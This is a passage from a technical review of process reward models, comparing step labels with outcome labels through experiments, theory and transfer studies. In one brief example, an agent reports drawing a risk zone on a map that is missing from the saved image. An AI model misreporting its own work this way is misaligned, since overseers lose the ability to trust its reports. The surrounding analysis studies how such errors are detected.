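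When $p_{ij}=1$, this loss is zero if both scores are 1 or both are 0, as intended. When $p_{ij}=0$, it reduces to $a_ia_j(1-a_i)(1-a_j)$, which is the same whether the scores are 0.9 and 0.9 or 0.9 and 0.1. So the pair prior can pull together the scores of very similar steps, but it does not push apart the scores of very dissimilar ones.

The total loss is a weighted average of the three losses. According to an appendix on noisy priors, a grid search chooses the weights, so a useless prior should end up with a weight near zero. The weights work much like the prior strength $\kappa$, except that each weight is the same for every step in the dataset.

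In the last stage, the trained model produces *pseudo-labels*. If a solution is correct, all its steps get the label "correct". If it is incorrect, each step gets the label to which the model assigns the higher probability. If every step would then be "correct", the lowest-scoring one gets the label "incorrect" instead. A new model then trains on these labels.

Makhija and colleagues tested FRACTAL on several tasks. The table gives the AUC for finding the relevant steps or sentences. The last column gives FRACTAL's improvement over chance (0.5) as a share of the improvement achieved by a model trained on labels for every step or sentence.

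| Task | Full step or sentence labels | Whole-text labels only | FRACTAL | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps in maths solutions (PRM800K) | 0.652 | 0.562 | 0.593 | 61% |
| Sentences that answer a question (MultiSpanQA) | 0.734 | 0.662 | 0.687 | 80% |
| Unsupported sentences in summaries (AquaMuSe) | 0.878 | 0.747 | 0.815 | 83% |
| Unsupported sentences in summaries (WikiCatSum) | 0.831 | 0.478 | 0.643 | 43% |
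| Relevance of sentences in answers (QA-Feedback) | 0.652 | 0.511 | 0.537 | 24% |

FRACTAL's result on PRM800K is a real improvement, but much less impressive than the paper's figure of 90% of supervised performance implies. That figure is a ratio of raw AUCs, and random guessing would score 77% on the same measure. Measured above chance, FRACTAL achieves about 61% of the gain from full supervision, and the version without priors or pseudo-labels achieves about 41%.

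Even these shares are rough, because an appendix lists different AUCs for the same comparison (0.613 for full supervision, 0.597 for FRACTAL and 0.569 without priors), which would raise the shares to 86% and 61%. Accuracy, unlike AUC, fell from 0.671 without priors to 0.618 with FRACTAL, but the accuracy figures are hard to trust. The appendix gives the supervised model a precision of 0.902 and a recall of 0.993, which together imply an accuracy of at least 88%, but the same row lists 0.709.

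It is also unclear why the priors help in mathematics. Similarity to the question has an AUC of 0.51 by itself, so it contains almost no information about which steps are correct. (The cancelling step, for example, is very similar to its question, since both are about the digits of 16/64.) Yet adding the point prior to the bag loss raised the AUC from 0.562 to 0.573. The pair prior alone raised it to 0.577, both together to 0.588, and pseudo-labelling to 0.593. These gains are about the size of the variation between training runs. The priors may mainly stop the model from fitting noise in the outcome labels, in which case other forms of regularisation might work as well. In WikiCatSum, by contrast, a prior was almost as accurate by itself as the full method. A separate model that checks whether the source supports a sentence had an AUC of 0.639 without any training on the task, against 0.643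 for FRACTAL.

The scorer was also weak. It combined a Sentence-T5 Large text encoder with a small network of 73,728 parameters. It was given the question and a single step, without the earlier steps, so it could not detect many mistakes. For example, a step may solve correctly for $x$ but use an incorrect equation from an earlier step. This probably explains why even full supervision reached only 0.652. A current language model already has far better priors, and text similarity seems unlikely to add much to them.

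In the most useful comparison, from another appendix, Makhija and colleagues trained the model on only a random 20% of the step labels. It had an AUC of 0.592, compared with 0.593 for FRACTAL without any step labels. By this measure, labels on 98,000 whole solutions plus the priors were about as useful as labels on 133,000 steps. Combining the two gave 0.599, so they seem to supply largely the same information, at least to this scorer. On WikiCatSum, the combination did worse than the 20% of sentence labels alone (0.662 against 0.773).

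FRACTAL's step scores were still useful as a reward. A model trained on them correctly answered 24.17% of PRM800K test problems, compared with 18.93% for a model trained on whole-solution rewards. Makhija and colleagues expect implicit PRMs to do better in mathematics because those models take the order of the steps into account.

### Implicit PRMs

An *implicit PRM* is an ORM with a particular form that allows a user to read off step scores without ever training on them. The method needs two language models, a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a copy $\pi_\theta$ that undergoes training. The reward for a complete solution $y$ to problem $x$ is

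$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. Training on outcome labels raises this reward for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others. A language model's probability for a text is a product over its parts, so the log-ratio splits into a sum over steps, and the reward for step $t$ is

$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

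With $\beta=0.05$, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, a step gets a reward of about −0.12 if the trained model assigns it a tenth of the probability that the reference model does.

Yuan and colleagues justify this with an identity. Let $q_t$ be the sum of the step rewards up to step $t$. Then

$$q_t=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\mid x,y_{\le t}\right]$$

The expectation is over all the ways the reference model might continue the trace. The identity holds because $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole solution, and the part of this ratio after step $t$ averages to exactly one. So $q_t$ summarises the model's rewards for every possible continuation without sampling any. It approaches their average when $\beta$ is very large, like a soft rollout label, and their maximum when $\beta$ is very small, like a hard one. Yuan and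 colleagues argue that a value in between could reduce the errors of both labels.

Because the identity holds for any two language models, trained or not, it can't show that the step scores or the model's own outcome score are right. It guarantees only that they are consistent with each other.

The experiments used 33,000 maths problems with eight solutions each. In best-of-N selection, implicit PRMs beat a reimplementation of Math-Shepherd with a small fraction of the computation, and further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no improvement. Implicit PRMs are much worse at locating errors. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained them from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter model. The resulting PRMs scored 26.7 on ProcessBench with 3,200 labelled traces and 41.5 with 197,000. Without this training,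 the same model scored 63.8 when prompted to check the solutions. Prompting therefore made better use of the model's existing knowledge of correct reasoning than implicit PRM training did.

### Rewarding a written check

The same paper's method, TIPS, builds on that ability. The model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning about the steps, labels each step and then predicts whether the solution is correct. Reinforcement learning rewards the entire response if this prediction is right. Nobody checks the step labels, but a response that finds the real mistake is more likely to end with the right prediction, so training should favour careful checking.

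With only 3,200 outcome labels, TIPS raised the ProcessBench score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 63.8 to 77.7. The score of a version of the model built for longer reasoning rose from 60.3 to 85.2. For comparison, GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 and Claude 4.7 Opus scored 79.3 when prompted without further training, and o1-mini scored 87.9.

The paper supports the method with a lower bound on how much the written reasoning $Z$ reveals about the true step labels $Y$:

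$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\ \ge\ H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

$R$ is the model's internal representation before it writes anything, and $D$ is the true outcome. The first term on the right is how uncertain the outcome is at that point. The second is the uncertainty that corresponds to the model's error rate $P_e$ on outcomes, and the third is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when all the step labels are known. If the two outcomes are equally likely beforehand, the model errs 10% of the time, and the step labels fully determine the outcome, the bound is 1 − 0.47 − 0, or 0.53 bits.

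The outcome is a yes-or-no variable, so the bound can never exceed one bit, and that bit may only concern whether a mistake exists somewhere. The bound therefore can't explain why TIPS locates mistakes so well. More likely, the model could already check steps, and training on outcomes taught it to do so reliably. The 3,200 yes-or-no labels contain at most 3,200 bits, far too few to teach a model algebra. If so, the success of TIPS is mostly evidence of how well a pretrained model can already judge steps. The paper predicts weaker results where a model can guess the outcome without checking the steps, and where the base model is too weak to reason about them.

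### Joining outcomes to a few step labels

Where some expert step labels exist, they can be combined with a larger number of outcome labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* does this by keeping track of whether the reasoning is in a valid state after each step. For step $t$ the model predicts a *break* probability $\alpha_t$, the chance that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and a *repair* probability $\beta_t$, the chance that it fixes an earlier error. (This $\beta_t$ is unrelated to the constant in implicit PRMs.) If $g_t$ is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step $t$, then

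$$g_t=g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)+(1-g_{t-1})\,\beta_t,\qquad g_0=1$$

Without repairs, $g_t$ is the product of the terms $1-\alpha_t$, which is the formula for an error-free run, except that the risk now depends on the text of each step. Expert labels for step $t$ train $g_t$, and outcome labels train the value after the last step. That value depends on every earlier break and repair, so outcome labels also affect the scores of earlier steps.

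In the 16/64 trace, suppose the break probabilities are 0.02, 0.90 and 0.05, and every repair probability is 0.05. Then $g_t$ is 0.98 after step 1, 0.10 after step 2 and 0.14 at the end. Because the outcome label is "correct", training pushes the final value up. Its strongest effect is to wrongly lower the break probability of step 2. The next strongest, about half as large, is to raise the repair probability of step 3. Only step labels on similar mistakes can counteract this. In the experiments, a language model had helped filter doubtful examples out of the outcome data, so there were probably fewer such lucky traces than usual.

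The main experiments took their step labels from 20% of PRM800K and used about three outcome-labelled traces for each step-labelled one. The table compares models trained on step labels, outcome labels, or both. Beam search here extends several partial traces at once and keeps only the highest-scoring ones after each step.

| Training labels | Best-of-N accuracy | Beam search accuracy | ProcessBench score |
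|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels only | 72.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 |
| Outcome labels only | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.2 |
| Both | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 |

Adding step labels to outcome labels barely improved the choice among finished solutions. Neither kind of label worked well alone for locating errors, and combining them improved the score by at least 7.5 points. Training on step labels alone lost nearly as much on ProcessBench as outcome-only training, though the paper stresses only the outcome-only loss. Part of the benefit of combining them came from letting outcomes influence the earlier steps. When the experimenters blocked this, the ProcessBench score fell to 61.8. Removing repairs lowered it less, to 64.5, possibly because ProcessBench only requires finding the first error.

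Mixing the two kinds of label helped more here than in FRACTAL, where adding 20% of the step labels barely helped. The scorer here was a four-billion-parameter language model that reads all the earlier steps, so it could probably learn more from both kinds of label.

### Outcomes and the actions of agents and robots

The link between steps and outcomes is often weaker for agents than in mathematics. A tool call may be wasteful but harmless, and a sound plan may fail because a website is down. TIPS helped less on agent tasks. Fan, Cong and colleagues used AgentProcessBench to measure how often a model identifies the first wrong action. The model that had gained about 25 points on ProcessBench improved from 43.7% to 49.1%. A larger model improved by 17.2 points on one set of tasks but got 3.2 points worse on another.

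Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, compared step labels with outcome labels directly, on a robot arm in a toy kitchen. A small classifier read how uncertain the robot's control model was about each action and decided whether to ask a person for help. One version learned from step labels, in which an annotator marked each action that did not contribute to progress. The other learned only from whether the whole episode succeeded. It combined the step scores $\ell_t$ (as log-odds) into an episode score with a soft version of the maximum,

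$$\tilde\ell=\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_t e^{\lambda \ell_t},\qquad \lambda=6$$

so one alarming step is enough to predict failure. This is the weakest-step idea again, with high scores now meaning trouble.

Karli and colleagues measured performance by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of help requests that were justified) and recall (the share of needed requests that the classifier made). The version trained on episode labels predicted which episodes would fail about as well as the version trained on step labels (0.751 versus 0.752), but it was much worse at identifying the steps where the robot needed help (0.288 versus 0.782). It was usually right when it asked for help, with a precision of 0.853, but it asked at only 18.5% of the steps where the robot needed it.

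Some of this gap comes from the training objective. One high score in a failed episode is enough to keep the loss low, so training doesn't push the classifier to flag the other bad steps. In a real-time test, it triggered an average of 1.6 help requests per failed episode, compared with 7.1 for the version trained with step labels. A lower threshold might have caught some of the missed steps.

Help is most useful before a failure becomes irreversible, so timing matters too. In failed episodes, the version with episode labels triggered its first help request at about step 8, and the version with step labels did so between steps 5 and 6. But the version with step labels also interrupted successful episodes more often, 0.71 times per episode compared with 0.12. Adding episodes with new objects and layouts to the training and test data did little to close the gap in finding the right steps; the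 scores became 0.731 and 0.326.

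## When does theory say step labels are indispensable?

In the robot kitchen, the classifier trained on episode outcomes predicted failures well but missed most of the steps where the robot needed help. A better training method might fix that, or the outcomes might not contain enough information about single steps. Two theoretical papers appear to disagree about this. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from outcomes is not much harder than learning from step labels, given good data. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) proves that judging an early step from outcomes can take exponentially many outcomes. Both can be right, mainly because the first result is about finding a good way to act and the second is about whether a particular step was valid.

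### Outcomes can be enough to learn a good policy

A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next step, and a language model is one example. Jia and colleagues start from traces that an existing policy has already produced. Each trace comes with a total reward, which is the sum of unknown rewards for its steps. Their method finds the step rewards whose sums best match the totals, then passes them to any training algorithm that expects step rewards. If the true reward function is among the candidates, then with high probability

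$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\ \lesssim\ H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the average total reward of a new policy $\pi$, and $\hat J(\pi)$ is the average that the fitted rewards predict. $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of traces, $|\mathcal R|$ the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the allowed chance of failure. For a fixed accuracy, $n$ grows with $H^3$ rather than exponentially, so traces twice as long need at most about eight times as much data.

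The condition concerns $C$, the *coverage* number. $C$ is the largest ratio, across all pairs of situation and action, of how often the pair occurs under the new policy to how often it occurs in the old data. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two methods available at each. The old policy chose between them at random, and the new one always uses the first. If the situation after a step doesn't depend on which method was used, $C$ is 2. Comparing whole traces would instead give $2^{20}$, about a million, because the old policy rarely used the first method at all 20 steps.

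The smaller number suffices even though the fitted rewards could be much too high at one step and much too low at the next while the totals still matched. The proof shows that these errors do little harm. If the old traces reached the same situation by many routes, the error accumulated before it must be nearly the same on every route, or some totals would not match. The opposite error in later steps then cancels it for the new policy too.

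The condition is hard to meet for language models. If the situation is the entire text so far, different traces never reach the same situation, and Jia and colleagues note that $C$ then essentially becomes the whole-trace number. The theorem is useful for language models only if many different texts can count as the same situation, for example because they have established the same facts.

Their theorem also covers only data that already exist. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis to a learner that collects its own data. Under a related coverage condition, learning from outcomes again takes only modestly more trials than learning from step rewards. But they also construct two-step problems where $d$ features determine the reward, and learning takes a number of trials proportional to $d^2$ with step rewards but exponential in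 $d$ with outcomes. So short traces don't guarantee that outcomes will be enough.

### How the trace of a wrong step fades

Emadi considers two hypotheses that differ only in whether step $t$ is sound or contains an error. Let $\Delta^2$ measure how different the state of the reasoning is immediately afterwards under the two hypotheses (it is a chi-squared divergence, which is zero if they predict exactly the same thing). Each later step preserves at most a fraction $\eta$ of this difference, so telling the hypotheses apart with total error $\varepsilon$ requires

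$$n\ \ge\ \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2}$$

outcomes. If $\eta$ is below 1, this number grows exponentially with the distance to the end.

The gap in success rates between a sound step and a wrong one fades because sound reasoning can go wrong later and faulty reasoning can recover. Suppose each later step breaks valid reasoning with probability 0.05 and repairs invalid reasoning with probability 0.15, and the answer is right exactly when the reasoning is valid at the end. Each later step then multiplies the gap by 1 − 0.05 − 0.15 = 0.8.

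The number of continuations needed from each version of the step is roughly

$$n\approx 7.85\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. This is the standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

| Steps remaining | Success after a sound step | Success after a wrong step | Continuations needed from each |
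|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.2% | 50.4% | 29 |
| 10 | 77.7% | 66.9% | 270 |
| 20 | 75.3% | 74.1% | 22,000 |
| 30 | 75.0% | 74.9% | 1.9 million |

With 20 steps remaining, the wrong step lowers the success rate by only 1.2 percentage points. Sixteen continuations, the number used for BetaPRM's training labels, would be far too few to detect that difference.

For a fixed number of outcomes, the same bound gives a *critical horizon*, the greatest distance from the end at which a step can still be judged:

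$$H_{\text{crit}}\approx\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

With a million outcomes and $\Delta^2=0.1$, this is about 110 steps if $\eta=0.9$ and 32 if $\eta=0.7$. Doubling the number of outcomes adds 6.6 steps at $\eta=0.9$ and about two at $\eta=0.7$.

Nobody seems to know $\eta$ for real models, so it is unclear how much this limits them. Emadi confirmed the decay on synthetic chains with a chosen $\eta$, but the experiments with a language model measured other quantities, including the correlation between outcomes of attempts at the same grade-school maths problem. That correlation was about 0.49, which means 16 attempts per problem give about as much information as two independent ones. The correlation matters for conclusions about a kind of step across many problems, because attempts at one problem share its difficulty. It matters less for the success rate from one particular step,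 because continuations sampled separately from the same text are independent.

### What labelling every k-th step buys

A check partway through a trace shortens the distance the signal must travel. If the next check after step $t$ comes at step $u$, the exponent in the bound falls from $H-t$ to $u-t$. The worst-placed step is at the start of the longest unchecked stretch. Emadi shows that equal spacing is therefore best when the signal fades evenly. When it fades unevenly, the checks should be closer together where it fades fastest.

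The table applies the bound to a 100-step trace with $\eta=0.7$ and $\Delta^2=0.1$, leaving out the factor $(1-\varepsilon)^2$. The last column is the number of traces times the number of checks in each.

| Checks per trace | Longest gap | Traces needed | Checks in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 0 |
| 3 | 25 | 75,000 | 220,000 |
| 9 | 10 | 350 | 3,200 |
| 33 | 3 | 29 | 960 |
| 99 | 1 | 14 | 1,400 |

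Three checks per trace make an otherwise impossible task feasible. Emadi's rule is to use the fewest checks that bring every step within the critical horizon, which is three for a budget of a million traces. This keeps checks per trace low, but if expert time is the main constraint, the total number of checks across all traces matters more. That total is lowest when checks are about $1/\ln(1/\eta)$ steps apart, which is roughly every third step here and every ninth or tenth if $\eta=0.9$. Sparse labels therefore save much less expert work than the number of checks per trace suggests.

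The saving also depends on what a check covers. In this model, a check measures the state of the reasoning so far, as a measurement on a half-finished microchip reflects all the earlier stages of production. A label that covers only the algebra in step 25 would give no information about step 10. To certify that everything up to step 25 is sound, an expert may have to read all 25 steps, in which case labelling fewer steps reduces the number of verdicts but saves little reading. Spaced checks are most attractive where the intermediate state can be tested directly, for example by running half-finished code.

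### Why the two results are compatible

Coverage can explain only part of the apparent conflict. Emadi argues that the coverage number grows exponentially in long chains, so the guarantee from Jia and colleagues becomes empty. That is a fair point about long texts. But in the example with breaks and repairs, the coverage number stays below a fixed limit however long the trace is, because the old policy regularly visits both valid and invalid states, and judging a step 20 steps from the end still takes tens of thousands of outcomes.

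The more important difference between the results is what the learner has to find out. A policy that makes that wrong step loses 1.2 points of success, so a learner that only has to come within five points of the best policy never needs to notice the error. Coming within one point takes far more data, because the number of traces in the theorem grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. The number of outcomes needed to detect a step likewise grows with the inverse square of the step's effect. Roughly speaking, then, outcomes are uninformative about exactly those single steps that hardly affect them.

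This is reassuring if only the final result matters, but much less so for oversight. The invented blood test in the medical trace did not change the diagnosis, but a hospital would still want to know about it.

The cancelled 6s show how far apart the two aims can be. Jia and colleagues prove that a step's *advantage*, meaning how much it changes the expected final reward under some fixed policy, is a sound reward for training. Cancelling the 6s leads almost certainly to 0.25, so its advantage is zero or slightly positive, and a learner that cares only about outcomes has no reason to avoid it on this problem. (They also show that the success rate after each step, which is what rollout labels estimate, can be a bad reward. In one constructed problem, maximising its sum leads to a policy at least a third of the maximum reward below the best.)

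The theorem also assumes that the outcome is a sum of step rewards. A right-or-wrong verdict fits this if the last step gets the whole reward, but then the fitted step rewards give no information about the earlier steps. If each step's reward is instead its validity, the verdict is the product of the step rewards rather than their sum.

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, divide each trace into $m$ equal segments and compare two kinds of feedback: the sum of rewards in each segment, or a noisy thumbs-up or thumbs-down verdict on it. More segments hardly help when the learner sees sums. With verdicts, the bound on the reward lost during learning contains the factor $\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible step reward. For 20 steps and $r_{\max}=1$, this factor is about 22,000 with one verdict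 per trace but only 12 with four. A long segment may almost always get the same verdict, which then reveals little about any single action. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) also derives a bound that grows exponentially with segment length, for larger problems.

### When the prior decides the answer

A quantity is *identifiable* from some kind of data if different values of it would produce different data. Outcomes alone can't identify whether step 2 of the 16/64 trace is valid, because a sound derivation and cancelling the 6s both give 0.25. In agent tasks, success may also depend on things outside the steps. If those things left half a bit of uncertainty about the outcome even when every step label was known, Fan and colleagues' lower bound on the information TIPS's written reasoning gives about the steps would fall from 0.53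 bits to 0.03.

A population-level prior, such as the teacher's experience with fractions, can fill such a gap, but outcomes can't correct it when both hypotheses predict them equally well. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than the other, and here that ratio is always 1. If the prior mistakenly gives the step a 95% chance of being valid, the estimate is still 95% after a million outcomes. In the shrinkage formula, real labels eventually outweigh any prior of fixed strength, but these outcomes never do, because they are not labels of the step's validity.

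When the signal is weak but not absent, the prior still dominates until many continuations have been sampled. For example, if a prior gives the wrong step with 20 steps remaining a 90% chance of being sound, 1,000 continuations would typically lower that probability only to about 86%, even if the two success rates are known exactly. Lowering it to 50% would take about 6,200 continuations.

More outcome data can even make things worse. A learner that assumes sound steps succeed more often than wrong ones will treat every answer of 0.25 as further evidence that cancelling the 6s is sound, and may eventually override a correct prior.

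## Do labels from other subjects, easier problems or other tasks carry over?

When outcomes don't show whether a step is valid, the judgment depends on the prior. The most detailed prior available is usually a PRM trained on step labels from elsewhere, most often competition mathematics. Such a PRM remains useful on harder mathematics but adds little in subjects far from it. For one kind of agent, selecting answers with such a PRM worked less well than a simple vote.

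### From easy problems to hard ones

Experts can often label easy problems reliably even when they struggle with hard ones. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether labels on easy problems are enough. They trained a PRM on step labels for problems at levels 1 to 3 of the MATH dataset, which grades difficulty from 1 to 5, then used it to choose among solutions to problems at levels 4 and 5. They used *weighted voting*, which adds up the scores of all traces that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Weighted voting beat majority voting, by a wider margin on the hard problems than on the easy ones.

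The PRM was much less useful as a training reward. A seven-billion-parameter model solved 12.2% of the hard test problems before reinforcement learning and 14.9% after training with PRM rewards, a gain of about seven problems out of roughly 260. It solved 14.1% after training on easy problems with only their final answers as the reward. On easy problems, training with PRM rewards raised accuracy from 28.2% to 45.4%.

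These results concern final answers, whereas ProcessBench tests the steps. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports ProcessBench scores for a PRM trained on PRM800K. On MATH problems, where its training labels came from, the PRM located 48.0% of first errors and passed 90.1% of error-free traces. On the hardest set, it located 29.8% and passed 86.3%, so most of the decline came from missed errors.

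Harder problems are harder for any scorer to check, so poor transfer probably doesn't explain the whole decline. Between the easiest and hardest sets, this PRM's score fell from 68.2 to 44.3. GPT-4o, which was only prompted to find errors, fell by about as much, from 79.2 to 53.5. Some PRMs fell much further. Skywork-PRM-7B, for example, went from 70.8 to 21.0.

A fairer test would compare easy labels with the same number of hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) does this for ordinary question answering. Training on easy data closed 70% to 100% of the gap between no training and training on hard data, although the benefit may shrink when the difference in difficulty is large. Easy data could be the better choice when the hard labels contained more mistakes. Step labels for hard problems seem likely to contain more mistakes, given how often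 ProcessBench's annotators disagreed about such problems.

### From mathematics to other subjects

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested mathematics PRMs on college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. The table shows the accuracy of the better of two public PRMs with 16 traces per question.

| Subject | Majority vote | Weighted by a mathematics PRM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
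| Mathematics | 62.40 | 67.20 | +4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53 | 61.47 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | 60.67 | +2.00 |
| Law | 35.93 | 36.28 | +0.35 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | 45.17 | +0.34 |
| Biology | 75.38 | 75.69 | +0.31 |
| History | 49.20 | 49.40 | +0.20 |

Each subject had at most 150 questions, so the gains in the last four rows amount to about half a question each. The PRM helped where the reasoning involved calculation and made little difference elsewhere.

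Zeng and colleagues then trained their own PRM, VersaPRM, on 84,098 traces from all 14 subjects. A language model with access to the correct answers labelled the steps. In a manual check of 90 traces, the researchers agreed with 83% of the "clean" verdicts and 70% of the "faulty" ones. Despite these noisy labels, VersaPRM improved on majority voting in law by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for the mathematics PRM. With training samples of equal size, a random mix of subjects worked better than mathematics alone, and slightly better even on mathematics questions.

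But VersaPRM had labels from every subject it was tested on, so its success doesn't show how well labels from one subject work in another. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring that by comparing scorers trained on labels from only the test subject with scorers trained on labels from all 14. Among models that output a score directly, the single-subject versions were much worse, so labels from the other 13 subjects helped. Models that first write out a check of the solution lost little when limited to one subject's labels, and sometimes improved, perhaps because they make better use of what they learned in pretraining.

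Lee and colleagues also found that PRMs lost their usual advantage over ORMs outside mathematics. The most reliable scorer was an ORM that checks the whole trace in writing, then gives one verdict. They attribute the PRMs' lost advantage to noisy step labels and long traces. If a PRM wrongly rejects 3% of sound steps, and one rejection is enough to fail a trace, it passes 86% of sound five-step traces but only 54% of sound 20-step traces (assuming independent mistakes). However, their tests only measured whether the final answer was right, so they show that noisy step labels can be a poor way to select answers in a new subject, but not that the ORM identifies sound reasoning.

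Other results are mixed. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025), PRMs with mathematical training improved code generation by an average of 4%. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), such a PRM consistently beat an ORM on mathematics, but on code and graduate-level science, which did better depended on the model's size. *GPRM* (2026) scored 0.71 on mathematics, 0.65 on code and 0.58 on graduate-level science when judging whole traces. Poor transfer probably doesn't fully explain the low science score, because a much larger general reward model scored only 0.59 there.

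Zheng and colleagues used MedPRMBench to test transfer between mathematics and medicine in both directions. The best mathematics PRM caught 31.7% of the erroneous steps in clinical reasoning, compared with 75.7% for a PRM trained on medical labels. The medical PRM scored 55.3 on ProcessBench without training on any mathematical step labels, about the same as the PRM800K model's 56.5.

The underlying model probably explains much of this apparently strong transfer from medicine to mathematics. The medical PRM started from Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, given the same medical training, scored slightly higher on medicine (87.2 compared with 86.6) but only 25.2 on ProcessBench. The medical labels may mainly have taught Qwen3 to report mathematical errors that it could already recognise.

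The medical scores may also be too high, because the test errors are artificial and the medical PRM was trained on errors made in the same way. When the PRM chose among 64 ordinary model-written answers to medical exam questions, it did worse than a majority vote in five of six settings. Using its scores to weight the votes helped, but only by 0.24 to 1.10 points.

### Looking up similar labelled steps

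An ordinary PRM learns from old labels during training. A *retrieval-based PRM* also looks up relevant labels each time it scores a step. Zhu and colleagues' version first uses embeddings to find questions similar to the new one, and puts them in the prompt with their labelled solutions. It then searches the solutions to similar questions for steps that resemble the one being scored. It matches questions first because similar steps can have different meanings in different problems. For example, the letter *p* might stand for a prime number in one problem and a probability in another.

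Retrieval raised the average ProcessBench score from 59.9 to 65.8. Retrieving only similar questions gave 65.0, and retrieving only similar steps gave 63.0. The gain was largest on grade-school problems (9.0 points) and smallest on MATH (3.6). One likely reason is that the PRM trained only on MATH problems, while the lookup pool also contained grade-school problems from Math-Shepherd, which could make up for their absence from the training labels.

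That is encouraging for moves to new subjects, but Zhu and colleagues tested only mathematics. They also acknowledge that similar wording doesn't guarantee similar mathematics. Even a mathematically similar example can mislead if its label is wrong. For example, a PRM checking a step that cancels the 6s in 16/64 might retrieve a solution that cancels the 6s in 26/65. That happens to give the right answer, 2/5, so a rollout label would probably mark the step "correct" and the retrieved example would support the mistake. An example that cancels the 6s in 16/62 would expose the mistake, because it gives 1/2 instead of 8/31.

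Some medical verifiers retrieve clinical documents, which supply facts rather than earlier verdicts. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the common practice of retrieving a fixed set of documents before the check begins, because the verifier then can't look up anything else while it checks the trace.

### From written reasoning to actions

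*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) used several PRMs to choose among a language-model agent's N attempts at each task. The agent wrote and ran code to answer questions about data files. The table shows accuracy on DABStep, a benchmark of such questions. DataPRM is the paper's own four-billion-parameter model, trained on about 7,000 data-analysis examples.

| Selection method | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
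|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34.66 | 37.11 | 38.00 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 29.56 | 26.89 | 24.00 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 30.22 | 31.33 | 29.11 |
| DataPRM | 37.11 | 39.77 | 40.89 |

Both mathematics PRMs did worse than the vote. The smaller one got worse as it had more attempts to choose from, so it often gave its highest scores to wrong attempts.

Qiu and colleagues identify two causes. General PRMs miss *silent errors*, where the code runs normally but does the wrong thing. In one example, the agent reported drawing a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a map and saved the image, but the zone wasn't in it. General PRMs also penalize useful exploration. An agent that doesn't know a file's layout may guess a column name, get an error message and then look up the right name. A PRM that has learned to treat the first error as fatal will give this attempt a low score even if everything afterwards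 is correct.

DataPRM can run its own code to check what a step did, which helps it catch silent errors. To allow for exploration, it gives each step one of three scores: 1 for a correct step, 0.5 for a mistake the agent can learn from and correct, and 0 for a mistake that leads to a dead end. A version with neither feature still reached 38.89 at N = 16. Letting it run code raised this to 39.77, and adding the three-level score raised it to 40.89. Each gain is about five tasks, so most of the advantage over the mathematics PRMs probably came from something else, such as training on data analysis. DataPRM also had the advantage of training on traces from the model it later scored.

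Other work on agents makes similar changes to the labels. *PRO-Step* (2026), which scores agents that search for information, keeps and labels the steps after a mistake because a better query can fix the mistake. For scientific reasoning with tools, *SCI-PRM* (2026) includes the tool call and its output in each step, so the scorer can compare the agent's reasoning with what the tool returned. AgentProcessBench's neutral label for exploratory actions serves the same purpose as DataPRM's 0.5.

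Partial credit can reward pointless exploration or penalize useful exploration, depending on how the step scores are combined. Suppose one attempt has three correct steps, and another has the same three plus four failed guesses that earn half credit each. The second attempt scores higher if the scores are added (5 to 3) but lower if they are averaged (0.71 to 1), even if the guesses were useful.

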